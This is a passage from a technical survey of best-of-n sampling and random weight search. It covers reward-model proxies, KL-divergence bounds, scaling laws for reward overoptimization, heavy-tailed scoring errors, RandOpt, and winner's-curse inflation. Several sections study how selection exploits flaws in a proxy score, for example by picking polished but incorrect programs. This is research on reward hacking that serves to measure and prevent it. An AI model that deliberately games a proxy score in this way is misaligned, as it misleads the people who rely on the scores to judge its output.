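| The true gain stops growing as the pool grows | The score has a ceiling, or the verifier accepts wrong candidates | Measure winners from several pool sizes with a more accurate score |
| The spread between trials does not shrink | Candidates share a common factor, or targets differ in difficulty | Repeat the search with the same target, then with a new batch of starting points |
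| Winners fall further than expected when measured again | The score is noisier than the pilot suggested | Measure the top candidates again and re-estimate r |
| Repeated measurements agree, but a different judge disagrees | The measurements share an error | Estimate r using the different judge |
| Larger pools produce worse winners | The proxy score fails at high values | Compare true and proxy scores among the top candidates only |
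| The pilot's best scores are higher or lower than predicted | The tail is not normal | Compare the average best of 10, 30 and 100 pilot candidates with the formula |

The winning candidate normally scores lower when it is measured again. When the noise has twice the spread of the true scores, the best of 1,000 single measurements averages 7.2 true-score standard deviations above the mean, but a second measurement of that winner averages only 1.45. In this case, the forecast is suspect only if second measurements average well below 1.45.

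A ceiling on the success rate can be hard to see in a small pilot. Suppose 30 percent of answers are correct, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If the searcher submits a random accepted answer, Iyengar's formula gives a success rate of 27 percent with one candidate, 58 percent with four, and at most 66 percent however many are drawn. On maths and programming problems with a simulated verifier, a power law fitted to success rates from 32 samples per problem continued to predict growth for larger samples, up to 8,192. Its average error on those larger samples was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for Iyengar's model, which includes the ceiling.

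## Applying the theory to answers sampled from language models

With language models, the candidates are answers to the same prompt, and a reward model scores them. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred, so its output is a proxy score. The hidden target is whatever makes an answer good, and nobody knows how many dimensions it has.

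The answers to a single prompt are still independent draws, so anyone who knows the distribution of their scores can use the earlier formulas. Researchers in this field usually measure the amount of selection by KL divergence instead of n. This lets them compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself and has no n.

### How far selection moves the answers

If no two answers have the same score and the model almost never produces the same answer twice, a random answer's rank u is uniform between 0 and 1, as before, and the rank of the best of n answers has density n u^(n−1). Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u by n u^(n−1).

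The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over selected answers:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u]

For the winner, −ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. This gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distribution of the best of 100 answers is therefore about 3.6 nats from the original distribution, whether the scores measure quality or a useless feature.

For language models, this formula is only an upper bound, because a model has a finite set of answers and can repeat them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, after many papers had treated the formula as exact. Suppose a model says yes or no with equal probability, and the reward model prefers yes. Selection can at most make the answer always yes, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100 and keeps growing with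 n.

The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is accurate to within 0.02 nats for n = 100. It works well for long answers and moderate n, but can be very inaccurate for short answers.

### The largest gain for a given divergence

A given divergence also limits how much the average score can rise. Let Q be the original distribution of answers and P the distribution after selection. For any score S with mean μ under Q, and any positive t, a standard inequality states that

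t E_P[S − μ] ≤ KL + ln E_Q[exp(t(S − μ))]

If S is normal under Q with standard deviation σ, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = sqrt(2 KL)/σ, so

gain ≤ σ sqrt(2 KL)

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this argument for the true score. The argument covers every method of changing the answers, including reinforcement learning. The bound also holds for non-normal scores if the last term is no larger than it would be for normal scores.

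The table compares the bound with the expected best of n normal scores, both in units of σ.

| Answers | KL divergence in nats | Largest possible gain | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 5.06 | 4.86 |

Best-of-n achieves more than 90 percent of the largest possible gain throughout, so no other method can do much better at the same divergence. These gains require ranking by the true score. If the ranking uses a proxy score that is jointly normal with the true score, the gain is multiplied by r, the correlation between the two scores.

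### The 2022 scaling law

Under that joint normal model, the true gain from best-of-n is roughly proportional to sqrt(KL) and never falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that it eventually falls. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human labelers. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences, selected answers with each proxy, and used the gold model's score as the true score.

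With d = sqrt(KL), the gain from best-of-n followed

gain = d (α − β d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this form using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d (α − β ln d), and the same improvement required a much larger KL divergence.

The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. Past the peak, the gain falls very slowly as n grows. If the peak is at a divergence of 6 nats, or about 1,100 answers, the gain at 60,000 answers is still about 91 percent of its maximum. Under the law, it returns to zero at about 70 billion answers.

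Gao and colleagues showed that independent normal errors cannot cause such a peak when the true scores are also normal, because the expected true score then rises linearly with the proxy score. The proxies' errors must therefore have had some other form. The law describes the measured decline but does not explain it.

They also found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and those trained on more gave higher true scores.

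### How much search the preference data can support

Aouad and colleagues derive such a rule from a simple model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The searcher knows the results of M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen before anything is known about their scores, and can move the distribution of answers by at most K nats. They prove that

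gain ≤ σ sqrt(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The bound with K was derived above. The other bound holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the remaining answers, so choosing one of them is on average no better than choosing at random. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected best of the 2pM answers that the data cover.

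To show that a searcher can come close to this bound, they take about sqrt(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the whole set. The searcher then draws a random subset of about e^K relevant answers and returns the one with the highest rank. The gain is about

σ sqrt(2 min(K, ln(p sqrt(2M))))

The logarithm of sqrt(M) is half that of M, so for large M and K the two results differ by a factor of at most sqrt(2). The gain therefore scales roughly as sqrt(min(ln M, K)). The same scaling holds when the comparisons are noisy, because each answer is compared many times and the errors average out.

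These results imply a limit on how much search is worthwhile. K is roughly ln n, so the useful number of answers grows at a rate between the square root of M and M. More comparisons bring modest gains. With p = 1 and unlimited search, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises sqrt(ln M) by 11 percent.

The theorem does not predict that more search does harm. If the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true score given the data, its average over the selected answers equals their average true score. A larger K cannot lower that average, because it only gives the searcher more options. In this model, too much search is wasteful, but it does harm only when the proxy is a worse estimate than the data allow.

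In the experiment, the gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gain at any n, so the results assume that the best n is known.

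For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in sqrt(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variance in this peak gain, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M, 80.3 percent for sqrt(M) and 57.1 percent for M. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better than sqrt(ln M), explaining 95.4 percent against 95.1 percent. For the larger proxies, sqrt(ln M) fitted better, and the difference was statistically significant with clean labels.

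The experiment is strong evidence that the gain grows logarithmically rather than as a power of M, but weaker evidence for the square root, because a plot of sqrt(ln M) against ln M departs from a straight line by only about 4 percent of its range between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the gain from more comparisons on the same prompts might follow a different curve.

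### How errors affect the highest-scoring answers

A larger search relies more heavily on the answers with the highest proxy scores. Let Q(u) now be the average true quality of answers whose proxy score has rank u. The winner's average true quality is then

V(n) = integral from 0 to 1 of Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this known formula to study when best-of-n fails. With 64 answers, the chosen answer comes from the top 1 percent of the score distribution about half the time. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still choose badly if it gives its highest scores to bad answers.

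One more answer changes the average quality by

V(n + 1) − V(n) = integral of u^n (1 − u) dQ(u)

The factor u^n is the probability that the current winner ranks below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new answer ranks above it. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the extra answer helps only if quality is still rising near that rank. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can have no more peaks and troughs than Q(u). If better-scoring answers are never worse on average, increasing n never lowers V(n).

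Whether Q(u) keeps rising depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the proxy adds an independent error with density f. A score of s requires an error of s − 1 if the answer is correct and of s if it is incorrect. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is correct are the original odds times

f(s − 1) / f(s)

The table gives the resulting probability for three error distributions with scale 1 when half of all answers are correct. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom represents heavy tails, which fall as a power of the error.

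| Proxy score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, higher scores are stronger evidence, because the larger s is, the less likely an error of s is compared with an error of s − 1. With Laplace errors, the ratio of these probabilities is the same for every score above 1, so the evidence stops getting stronger. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score provides almost no evidence about the answer.

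Gui and colleagues prove the same pattern for any true score with a finite range. With normal errors, the winner's quality rises towards the maximum as n grows, though very slowly. With Laplace errors, it levels off above the average. With heavy tails, it eventually returns to the average, so if any n beats random choice, some finite n is best. In the example with Student's t errors, the best n is only about 11.

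Normally distributed errors can also do harm if their spread depends on the answer's quality. When worse answers have more variable errors, the highest scores increasingly come from the worst answers as more answers are sampled. In one simulation, the proxy ranked random pairs of answers correctly 83 percent of the time, yet the selected answer's quality peaked at 32 samples and fell by 0.6 standard deviations by 512.

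Gui and colleagues also prove that no test with a limited number of answers can rule out a later decline, because even very rare heavy-tailed errors dominate a large enough search.

### How often real searches get worse

Gui and colleagues rarely found declines in their tests on real answers. They used PPE, a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from four language models, and tested 13 trained reward models on five tasks, for 65 combinations. In six of these, answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

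In only one of the 65 cases did accuracy clearly rise and then fall. With that case's reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest when selecting from two answers and 5.9 percentage points lower when selecting from 32. In three other cases, selection reduced accuracy from the start. The worst of these was InternLM2-7B, where the answer selected from 32 was 17.1 points less accurate than a random answer.

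None of the six reward models ranked pairs of programs much better than chance, and four did worse than chance. Ordinary ranking tests would have caught most of these failures. The incorrect programs with the highest scores tended to be longer and more polished than other incorrect programs, and were more likely to have valid syntax and documentation.

In a second study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each problem in two maths datasets, and four reward models scored them. When the reward model received both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of dataset and reward model showed a clear decline as the number of answers grew. When it received only the answer, one combination fell by 6.0 points between four answers and 256. That decline was no longer significant when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unusual input format may have caused it.

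These results do not contradict the 2022 experiments, which used much weaker proxies and searches of up to 60,000 answers. We cannot infer what happens at that scale from a pool of 32 answers.

### Correct and incorrect answers in competition

For problems with a definite answer, best-of-n succeeds when the best-scoring correct answer outscores every incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models this as a comparison of two maxima. If a fraction p of answers are correct, these are the highest score among about np correct answers and the highest among about n(1 − p) incorrect ones.

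Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means mu_c and mu_w and standard deviations sigma_c and sigma_w. When n is small, the highest-scoring answer tends to come from the group with the higher mean. As n grows, each group's maximum rises above its mean in proportion to its standard deviation, so the highest-scoring answer eventually comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. If mu_c is above mu_w but sigma_w is above sigma_c, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero.

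To estimate where the balance shifts, Yano and colleagues set the leading approximations to the two maxima equal:

mu_c + sigma_c sqrt(2 ln n) = mu_w + sigma_w sqrt(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((mu_c − mu_w)² / (2 (sigma_w − sigma_c)²))

For example, if the means differ by 2, with sigma_c = 1 and sigma_w = 1.5, the exponent is 4/(2 × 0.25) = 8 and n* is about 3,000. n* is very sensitive to the standard deviations. It falls to about 260 when sigma_w = 1.6 and rises to about 270,000 when sigma_w = 1.4.

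Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order estimate, and in their simulations it agreed well with the best number of answers. That agreement is not guaranteed. In this example, if half of all answers are correct, numerical integration gives the following accuracies:

| Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 25 | 87% |
| 3,000 | 72% |
| 63,000 | 47% |

Accuracy peaks at about 25 answers, far fewer than n*, because it starts to fall once a new top-scoring answer is more likely to be wrong than the one it replaces. At n*, the typical highest scores of correct and incorrect answers are equal, and incorrect answers are already selected about as often as correct ones.

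The formula also underestimates how many answers are needed to reach the crossing, because it uses sqrt(2 ln n), which overstates the typical maximum, and ignores the division of n into two groups. With exact normal tails and half the answers in each group, the typical maxima meet at about 63,000 answers instead of 3,000. The formula is most useful as a warning that a small difference in variance can matter in a large search.

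Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. In 71 percent of cases, correct answers had a higher mean reward than incorrect ones but a lower variance. Under the normal model, this guarantees that accuracy eventually declines as the number of answers grows. Yet for the four reward models with published figures, average accuracy across all problems kept rising up to 8,192 answers. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it rose from 33.5 percent with 32 answers to 39.5 percent with 8,192.

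The condition on the variances describes only what happens in the limit of large n. If the variances are nearly equal, the decline may not begin until n is far larger than any practical search would use. Real scores also differ from a normal distribution in the tails. On one dataset, a normal distribution fitted to the RAMO reward model's scores for correct answers passed a goodness-of-fit test on only 47 percent of problems, while a skewed Student's t distribution passed on 81 percent.

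### When more samples hurt

Gui and colleagues and Yano and colleagues use different terms to describe the same mechanism for correct and incorrect answers. If the scores of the two groups follow normal distributions with unequal variances, the size of the scoring error depends on the quality of the answer. In both accounts, whether a larger search helps or hurts depends on the proportion of correct answers among those with the very highest scores.

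| Account | Assumptions | When more samples hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal scores | True and proxy scores have a fixed positive correlation r | Never |
| Gao and colleagues | None about errors; a curve fitted to measurements | When sqrt(KL) exceeds α/(2β) |
| Aouad and colleagues | Normal true scores, with a proxy learned from M comparisons | Never with the best possible proxy; the gain stops growing when K reaches about ln M |
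| Gui and colleagues | True scores with a finite range, plus independent errors | When the errors have heavy tails and n is large enough |
| Yano and colleagues | Normal scores within the correct and incorrect groups | When incorrect scores vary more and n is large enough |

It is therefore worth measuring the true quality of the highest-scoring answers directly before a large search. The overall correlation between the scores, the distribution of proxy scores and the variance of incorrect answers are each insufficient alone.

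### Softer selection and earlier stopping

One way to rely less on the highest scores is to choose at random among the answers, with probabilities proportional to

exp(b × proxy score)

With b = 0, this is a random choice, and as b grows, it approaches best-of-n. Applied to the model's whole distribution of answers, this weighting gives the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence. When the scores are normally distributed, it reaches the bound σ sqrt(2 KL) exactly.

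Softer selection doesn't make the proxy more accurate. When Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with softer selection, the peak gain followed the same curve, and sqrt(ln M) explained 99.1 percent of the variance, compared with 99.2 percent for best-of-n. Its main benefit is that a searcher who has already generated many answers can weaken the selection without discarding any.

Gui and colleagues describe several recent methods that adjust the strength of selection. HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced in 2025, is for cases where the true score rises to a single peak and then falls. InferenceTimePessimism, which Huang and colleagues introduced the same year, replaces best-of-n with a cautious rule whose performance does not get worse as n grows. Best-of-Tails, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2026, estimates how heavy the tail of the proxy scores is and selects more cautiously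 when it is heavy.

The extreme scores in a heavy tail may belong to excellent answers, so a heavy tail is not necessarily a bad sign. In the PPE data, Gui and colleagues tested how well different measurements predicted where a limit on n would help. When they compared a case where the limit helped with one where it did not, the spread of the highest proxy scores ranked the first case higher only 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The true quality of the top-scoring answers did so 98 percent of the time, and ordinary ranking accuracy 97 percent. They did not test Best-of-Tails, which uses a different measure of the tail.

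They then used half the prompts to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. In the six programming cases with bad top scores, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points over the best of 32. A softened rule based on ranks gained the same amount. Across all 65 cases, the gains were 0.9 points for the limit and 0.7 for the softened rule, so neither method helps much unless the reward model is failing.

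Both methods need some answers with known quality. Yano and colleagues avoid this by fitting two normal distributions to the proxy scores as they arrive and treating the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. They stop sampling if the lower group varies more and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and a budget of 8,192 answers, the rule used 28 percent fewer samples and reached 39.4 percent accuracy instead of 39.5. With equal compute, it did about as well as or better than the stopping rule of Kalayci and colleagues.

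The rule can stop too early when incorrect answers have the higher mean and correct ones vary more, because accuracy would then fall at first and recover later. This combination occurred in only 1.4 percent of cases.

### What carries over from random vectors

Answers to the same prompt are sampled independently, but in a dataset of many prompts their scores are correlated because prompts differ in difficulty. A prompt's difficulty shifts the scores of all its answers together, so only the spread within each prompt contributes to the gain. If differences between prompts account for half the variance in scores, using the overall standard deviation overstates the gain by about 41 percent.

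The earlier pilot procedure works with prompts as the batches. However, differences in proxy scores between prompts may be meaningless. Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged. A searcher who wants to forecast results on new prompts should therefore estimate prompt difficulty from true scores.

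Besides their average score, prompts also differ in their share of correct answers and in the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues note that if quality peaks at a different rank for each prompt, the average over prompts can have several peaks, and no single n is best for all of them. The effect of selection also depends on which language model wrote the answers. On the programming problems, the top answers chosen by Eurus-RM-7B were 13 percentage points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

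The normal approximation is less reliable for language models than for Gaussian vectors. Aouad and colleagues examined their gold model's scores for four prompts, and all four distributions had a shorter upper tail than a normal distribution, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75. Even at −0.22, the skewness correction used earlier for sums of many terms lowers the typical best of 1,000 by about 0.35 standard deviations. At −0.75, the correction is too large to be reliable, so measuring the tail directly is better.

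The number of dimensions, d, has no clear equivalent for answers sampled from a language model. Neither the length of an answer nor the number of parameters in the model equals the number of independent ways in which answers vary in quality. Without d, a searcher cannot calculate (ln n)/d or tell in advance which regime applies. Neither the model of Aouad and colleagues nor the bound σ sqrt(2 KL) requires a dimension. A searcher can instead estimate the distribution of scores by sampling, at least down to the rarest scores in the sample.

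## Applying the theory to choosing among model weights and trained models

When the candidates are altered copies of one trained network, the dimension is the number of weights, often in the billions. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove that this number does not appear in the formula for the expected gain from random search, provided the alterations are small.

### The local-linear theorem

Let a be the gradient of the score at the current weights, a list of how fast the score rises as each weight increases. It plays the role of the hidden target. For a small change δ to the weights, the theorem assumes that

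change in score ≈ a·δ

Let σ now be the noise scale, the standard deviation of the change to each weight. The searcher draws n random changes with independent normal entries and keeps the one with the highest a·δ. The theorem has three parts:

1. For a random change, a·δ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ|a|.
2. The expected best value is σ|a| E(M_n), or about σ|a| sqrt(2 ln n).
3. For any direction b perpendicular to a, the winner's b·δ still has mean 0 and standard deviation σ|b|, whatever n is.

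The first two parts are the earlier results for Gaussian candidates scored by inner product, with every coordinate scaled by σ. For the third part, a·δ and b·δ are jointly normal with covariance σ² a·b = 0, so they are independent. A choice that depends only on a·δ therefore leaves the distribution of b·δ unchanged.

The number of weights can still matter, because it affects how small the changes must be. The next term in the expansion of the score is δ'Hδ/2, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Averaged over random changes, this equals σ²/2 times the sum of H's diagonal entries. Near well-trained weights the sum is usually negative, so call it −T. Every weight contributes to T, so T can grow with the size of the network. If the curvature term varies little between candidates, the best one improves the score by about

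σ|a| sqrt(2 ln n) − σ²T/2

The expected improvement is largest at noise scale σ = |a| sqrt(2 ln n)/T, where it equals |a|² ln n/T. It is zero at twice that scale.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested each random change together with its opposite to find the linear range. Half the difference between the two losses measures the linear part, and their average minus the original loss measures the curvature. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, changes beyond the linear range made the model worse.

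Random search at a noise scale of 0.0001, which is within that range, raised held-out accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by about 10 percentage points and did little damage to performance on other tasks. This result supports the theorem only indirectly, because it comes from a majority vote among several good candidates, while the theorem describes the single best one. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, curvature dominated at every scale and the search found nothing useful.

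### Searching in a smaller subspace

The result changes if every candidate must have the same length L. Suppose the searcher draws directions uniformly from a subspace with k dimensions, and let a_U be the part of a that lies in it. The earlier formula for candidates of fixed length then gives a·δ a standard deviation of

L |a_U| / sqrt(k)

A small subspace that contains most of a can therefore work better than a larger one that contains all of it.

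Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested this on two small language models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, training only a small set of added weights. They trained each model on two tasks, continued on one until the model forgot the other, and then retrained it briefly on both. They used the total change during retraining as a known useful direction, then searched at a fixed length inside several subspaces.

The table compares the measured gains with those given by the formula, with the gain in the first subspace set to 1. The "task plane" contains the main gradient directions for the task, measured before retraining.

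| Subspace | Dimensions | Share of the useful direction's squared length | Predicted relative gain | Measured relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 retraining steps | 10 | 77% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole retraining path | 16 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Path and task plane together | 32 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Task plane | 16 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The formula ranks the subspaces correctly but underestimates the differences between them. In a separate test on a network with about 500,000 weights, searching in the space of the early retraining steps raised accuracy by 9.0 percentage points, while searching in all directions with changes of the same length raised it by 0.3. A good subspace can therefore make a large difference, but finding this one required gradient descent.

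### RandOpt

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola applied random search to full-sized language models. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 altered copies of a model by adding random noise to all its weights, at a scale of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. It scores each copy on 200 training problems, keeps the best 50, and answers new questions by majority vote among them. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) measures the computation used in the search as the number of altered models times the number of problems, which here is a million generated answers. Each new question then requires 50 more generated answers, one from each model kept.

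Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and with evolution strategies, using equal training compute. Evolution strategies also draw random changes, but combine all the scores into one step and repeat. The table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a given number. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain maths problems, and in USPTO the model must classify chemical reactions.

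| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | USPTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0 | 79.8 | 58.6 | 38.5 |
| Original model, with voting | 12.8 | 82.5 | 60.8 | 43.2 |
| PPO | 35.3 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 44.7 |
| GRPO | 32.6 | 83.2 | 64.6 | 49.7 |
| Evolution strategies | 55.6 | 85.8 | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| RandOpt, with voting | 58.4 | 87.1 | 68.7 | 42.3 |
| Evolution strategies, with voting | 61.9 | 87.9 | 67.7 | 39.8 |

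RandOpt did better than reinforcement learning on the maths tasks and worse on chemistry, but the comparison gives RandOpt an advantage because the reinforcement learning models gave only one answer to each question. On Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, RandOpt reached 85.0 percent, while PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies reached between 68 and 71 percent. With voting, all three reached about 79 percent.

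The single best altered model improved on the original but did much worse than the vote of 50 models. To avoid generating 50 answers per question, Gan and Isola trained one model on the ensemble's answers. On GSM8K, this 3-billion-parameter model reached 84.3 percent, compared with 87.1 percent for the ensemble.

Some of the improvement came from better formatting. In Gan and Isola's analysis of a GSM8K search with 3,000 candidates, the original model had solved 19.0 percent of the test problems but written the answers in a format that the checker rejected. RandOpt corrected the format of these answers and solved another 12.3 percent of the problems, which the original model had answered incorrectly.

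### Small and large models

Under the linear theory, half of all random changes should improve the score. Gan and Isola tested 500 changes at a noise scale of 0.001 on Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. On GSM8K, the share of altered models that did at least as well as the original rose from 0 percent at half a billion parameters to 64 percent at 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8 to 60 percent.

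The smallest model was therefore well outside its linear range, as expected, since Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured that range at a tenth of this noise scale. The largest model's share was much closer to the predicted one half. Ties, or an unlucky measurement of the original model, could explain why it was above one half.

Even so, RandOpt raised the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.9 to 54.1 percent, while voting among repeated answers from the original model gave only 41.0 percent. Since good individual models were so rare, much of RandOpt's gain probably came from voting among models that made different mistakes.

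A simpler experiment suggests that varied training data makes random search easier. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves of several types, such as straight lines and waves. Random changes to its weights then produced different plausible continuations, including good ones for a test line. Random changes to an untrained network produced nothing useful. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so random changes had little to improve. It is unclear whether the same explanation holds for language models.

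### Do the weights need to change at all?

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues challenge the idea that RandOpt finds specialised models near the original weights. They kept all the weights fixed and added a random bias to the model's logits, the numbers that determine the probability of each next token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing every weight. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting.

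Their result is compatible with both RandOpt's gains and the theorem, but it weakens the claim that those gains reveal something special about the surrounding weights. In the theorem, the expected gain depends on how much the candidates' scores vary, and adding biases to the outputs may make those scores vary as much as changing billions of weights does. Their first-order analysis supports this by showing that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits.

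A small experiment in *When does RandOpt work?* found the largest effects when the search changed the first or last of three layers, but the post says more experiments are needed before drawing firm conclusions. Gan and Isola corrected a programming error that had applied identical noise to weight matrices of the same shape. With 600 candidates, independent noise gave 55.6 percent accuracy on Countdown, compared with 54.0 percent for the original code, so the error probably made little difference.

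### What happens to traits that nobody scored

Selecting a network for one skill can also change its other traits. Let b be the gradient of an unscored trait, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between a and b. Across random changes, the effects on the score and on the trait have correlation ρ. The argument for proxy scores then gives the trait's expected change in the winner:

ρ σ|b| E(M_n) ≈ ρ σ|b| sqrt(2 ln n)

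With 5,000 candidates, E(M_n) is about 3.68. A trait with ρ = 0.1 therefore rises by 0.37 of its own standard deviations on average, and one with ρ = −0.3 falls by 1.1. Larger searches move correlated traits further, in proportion to the gain in the score.

Even a trait with ρ = 0 typically moves up or down by about one standard deviation in a single winner. With many such traits, some will probably get noticeably worse. If 100 traits are unrelated to the score and to one another, the worst affected falls by about 2.5 standard deviations on average.

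A searcher can estimate ρ by measuring both the score and the trait on a random sample of candidates. With 100 candidates, the standard error is about 0.1. If the searcher can measure the trait on every candidate, they can prevent the average change by standardising both measurements and ranking candidates by

score − ρ × trait

This ranking is uncorrelated with the trait, and it multiplies the expected gain in the score by sqrt(1 − ρ²). When ρ is ±0.3, the gain falls by only about 5 percent.

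These formulas hold only in the linear range. With larger changes, curvature tends to damage any trait the original weights were already well tuned for, even if ρ is zero. Gan and Isola measured 500 altered models on seven tasks and found that the rankings on different tasks became less correlated as model size increased. They describe these models as specialists, better on some tasks and worse on others. A correlation of zero would leave the other tasks unchanged on average, so an average decline must come from negative correlations or curvature.

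### How a finite test set inflates the winner's score

Suppose n models are equally accurate, and the searcher tests each one on m questions. If each model answers a fraction p correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of s/sqrt(m), where s = sqrt(p(1 − p)). If the errors are independent across models, the highest measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by an average of

s E(M_n) / sqrt(m) ≈ s sqrt(2 ln n / m)

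If 5,000 models each have a true accuracy of 80 percent and are tested on 200 questions, the winner's score is about 10 percentage points too high. The leading approximation gives 11.7 points.

In practice, the models answer the same questions and often make the same mistakes. These shared errors act as a common factor, so they do not affect which model wins. If two models typically differ in correctness on a fraction q of the questions, sqrt(q/2) replaces s. When q is 0.1, the inflation in the example falls to about 5.8 points.

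Gan and Isola measured RandOpt's final accuracy on separate test problems, so this effect does not inflate their reported results. But noise in the 200-problem scores makes the choice of the best 50 less reliable.

Testing the winner on new questions takes much less computation than enlarging the selection test. With independent errors, reducing the inflation to one point would take about 22,000 questions for each of the 5,000 models. A new test of 1,600 questions, given only to the winner, has a standard error of one point and no inflation.

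### When a larger sample does not help

With a fixed number of candidates, the inflation disappears as the test set grows. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, asks what happens when the number of candidates grows too. In this model, a researcher tries n analyses of a sample of m observations and reports the highest estimate. Every analysis would give an unbiased estimate of the same quantity if the researcher had chosen it in advance. When the estimates are independent and normal with standard error s/sqrt(m), and (ln n)/m approaches a constant c, the reported estimate converges to

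true value + s sqrt(2c)

The inflation therefore persists when the number of analyses, n, grows exponentially with the number of observations, m. This is the exponential regime, with m in place of the dimension. If ln n grows more slowly than m, the inflation disappears.

The wrong answer can also be repeatable. In an example with 100 observations, 2,981 analyses, s = 1 and a true value of 0, the reported estimate averages 0.354 with a standard deviation of 0.033, while the estimate from an analysis chosen in advance would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.100. Two teams that repeat the whole search on new data will usually report similar numbers, even though they have only a 1 in 2,981 chance of choosing the same analysis, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

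For correlated analyses, Biau replaces E(M_n) with the Gaussian width w, the expected maximum of the standardised errors. The average inflation is then s w/sqrt(m), which persists if w² grows in proportion to m. For equally correlated analyses, w is sqrt(1 − ρ) E(M_n).

Analyses built from many small choices overlap more. Twenty yes-or-no choices produce about a million analyses. In Biau's model of such choices, w is sqrt(2 × 20/π), or about 3.57, compared with 4.86 for a million independent analyses, so the inflation is smaller but still substantial.

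A new sample removes the inflation because its errors did not affect the selection. This protection can fail if the researcher keeps checking results on the new sample and changes the analysis based on them. Biau also assumes that all the analyses estimate the same quantity, which isolates the effect of search. When candidates differ in true quality, as trained models usually do, part of the selected candidate's advantage is real.

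### Validation gains that do not carry over

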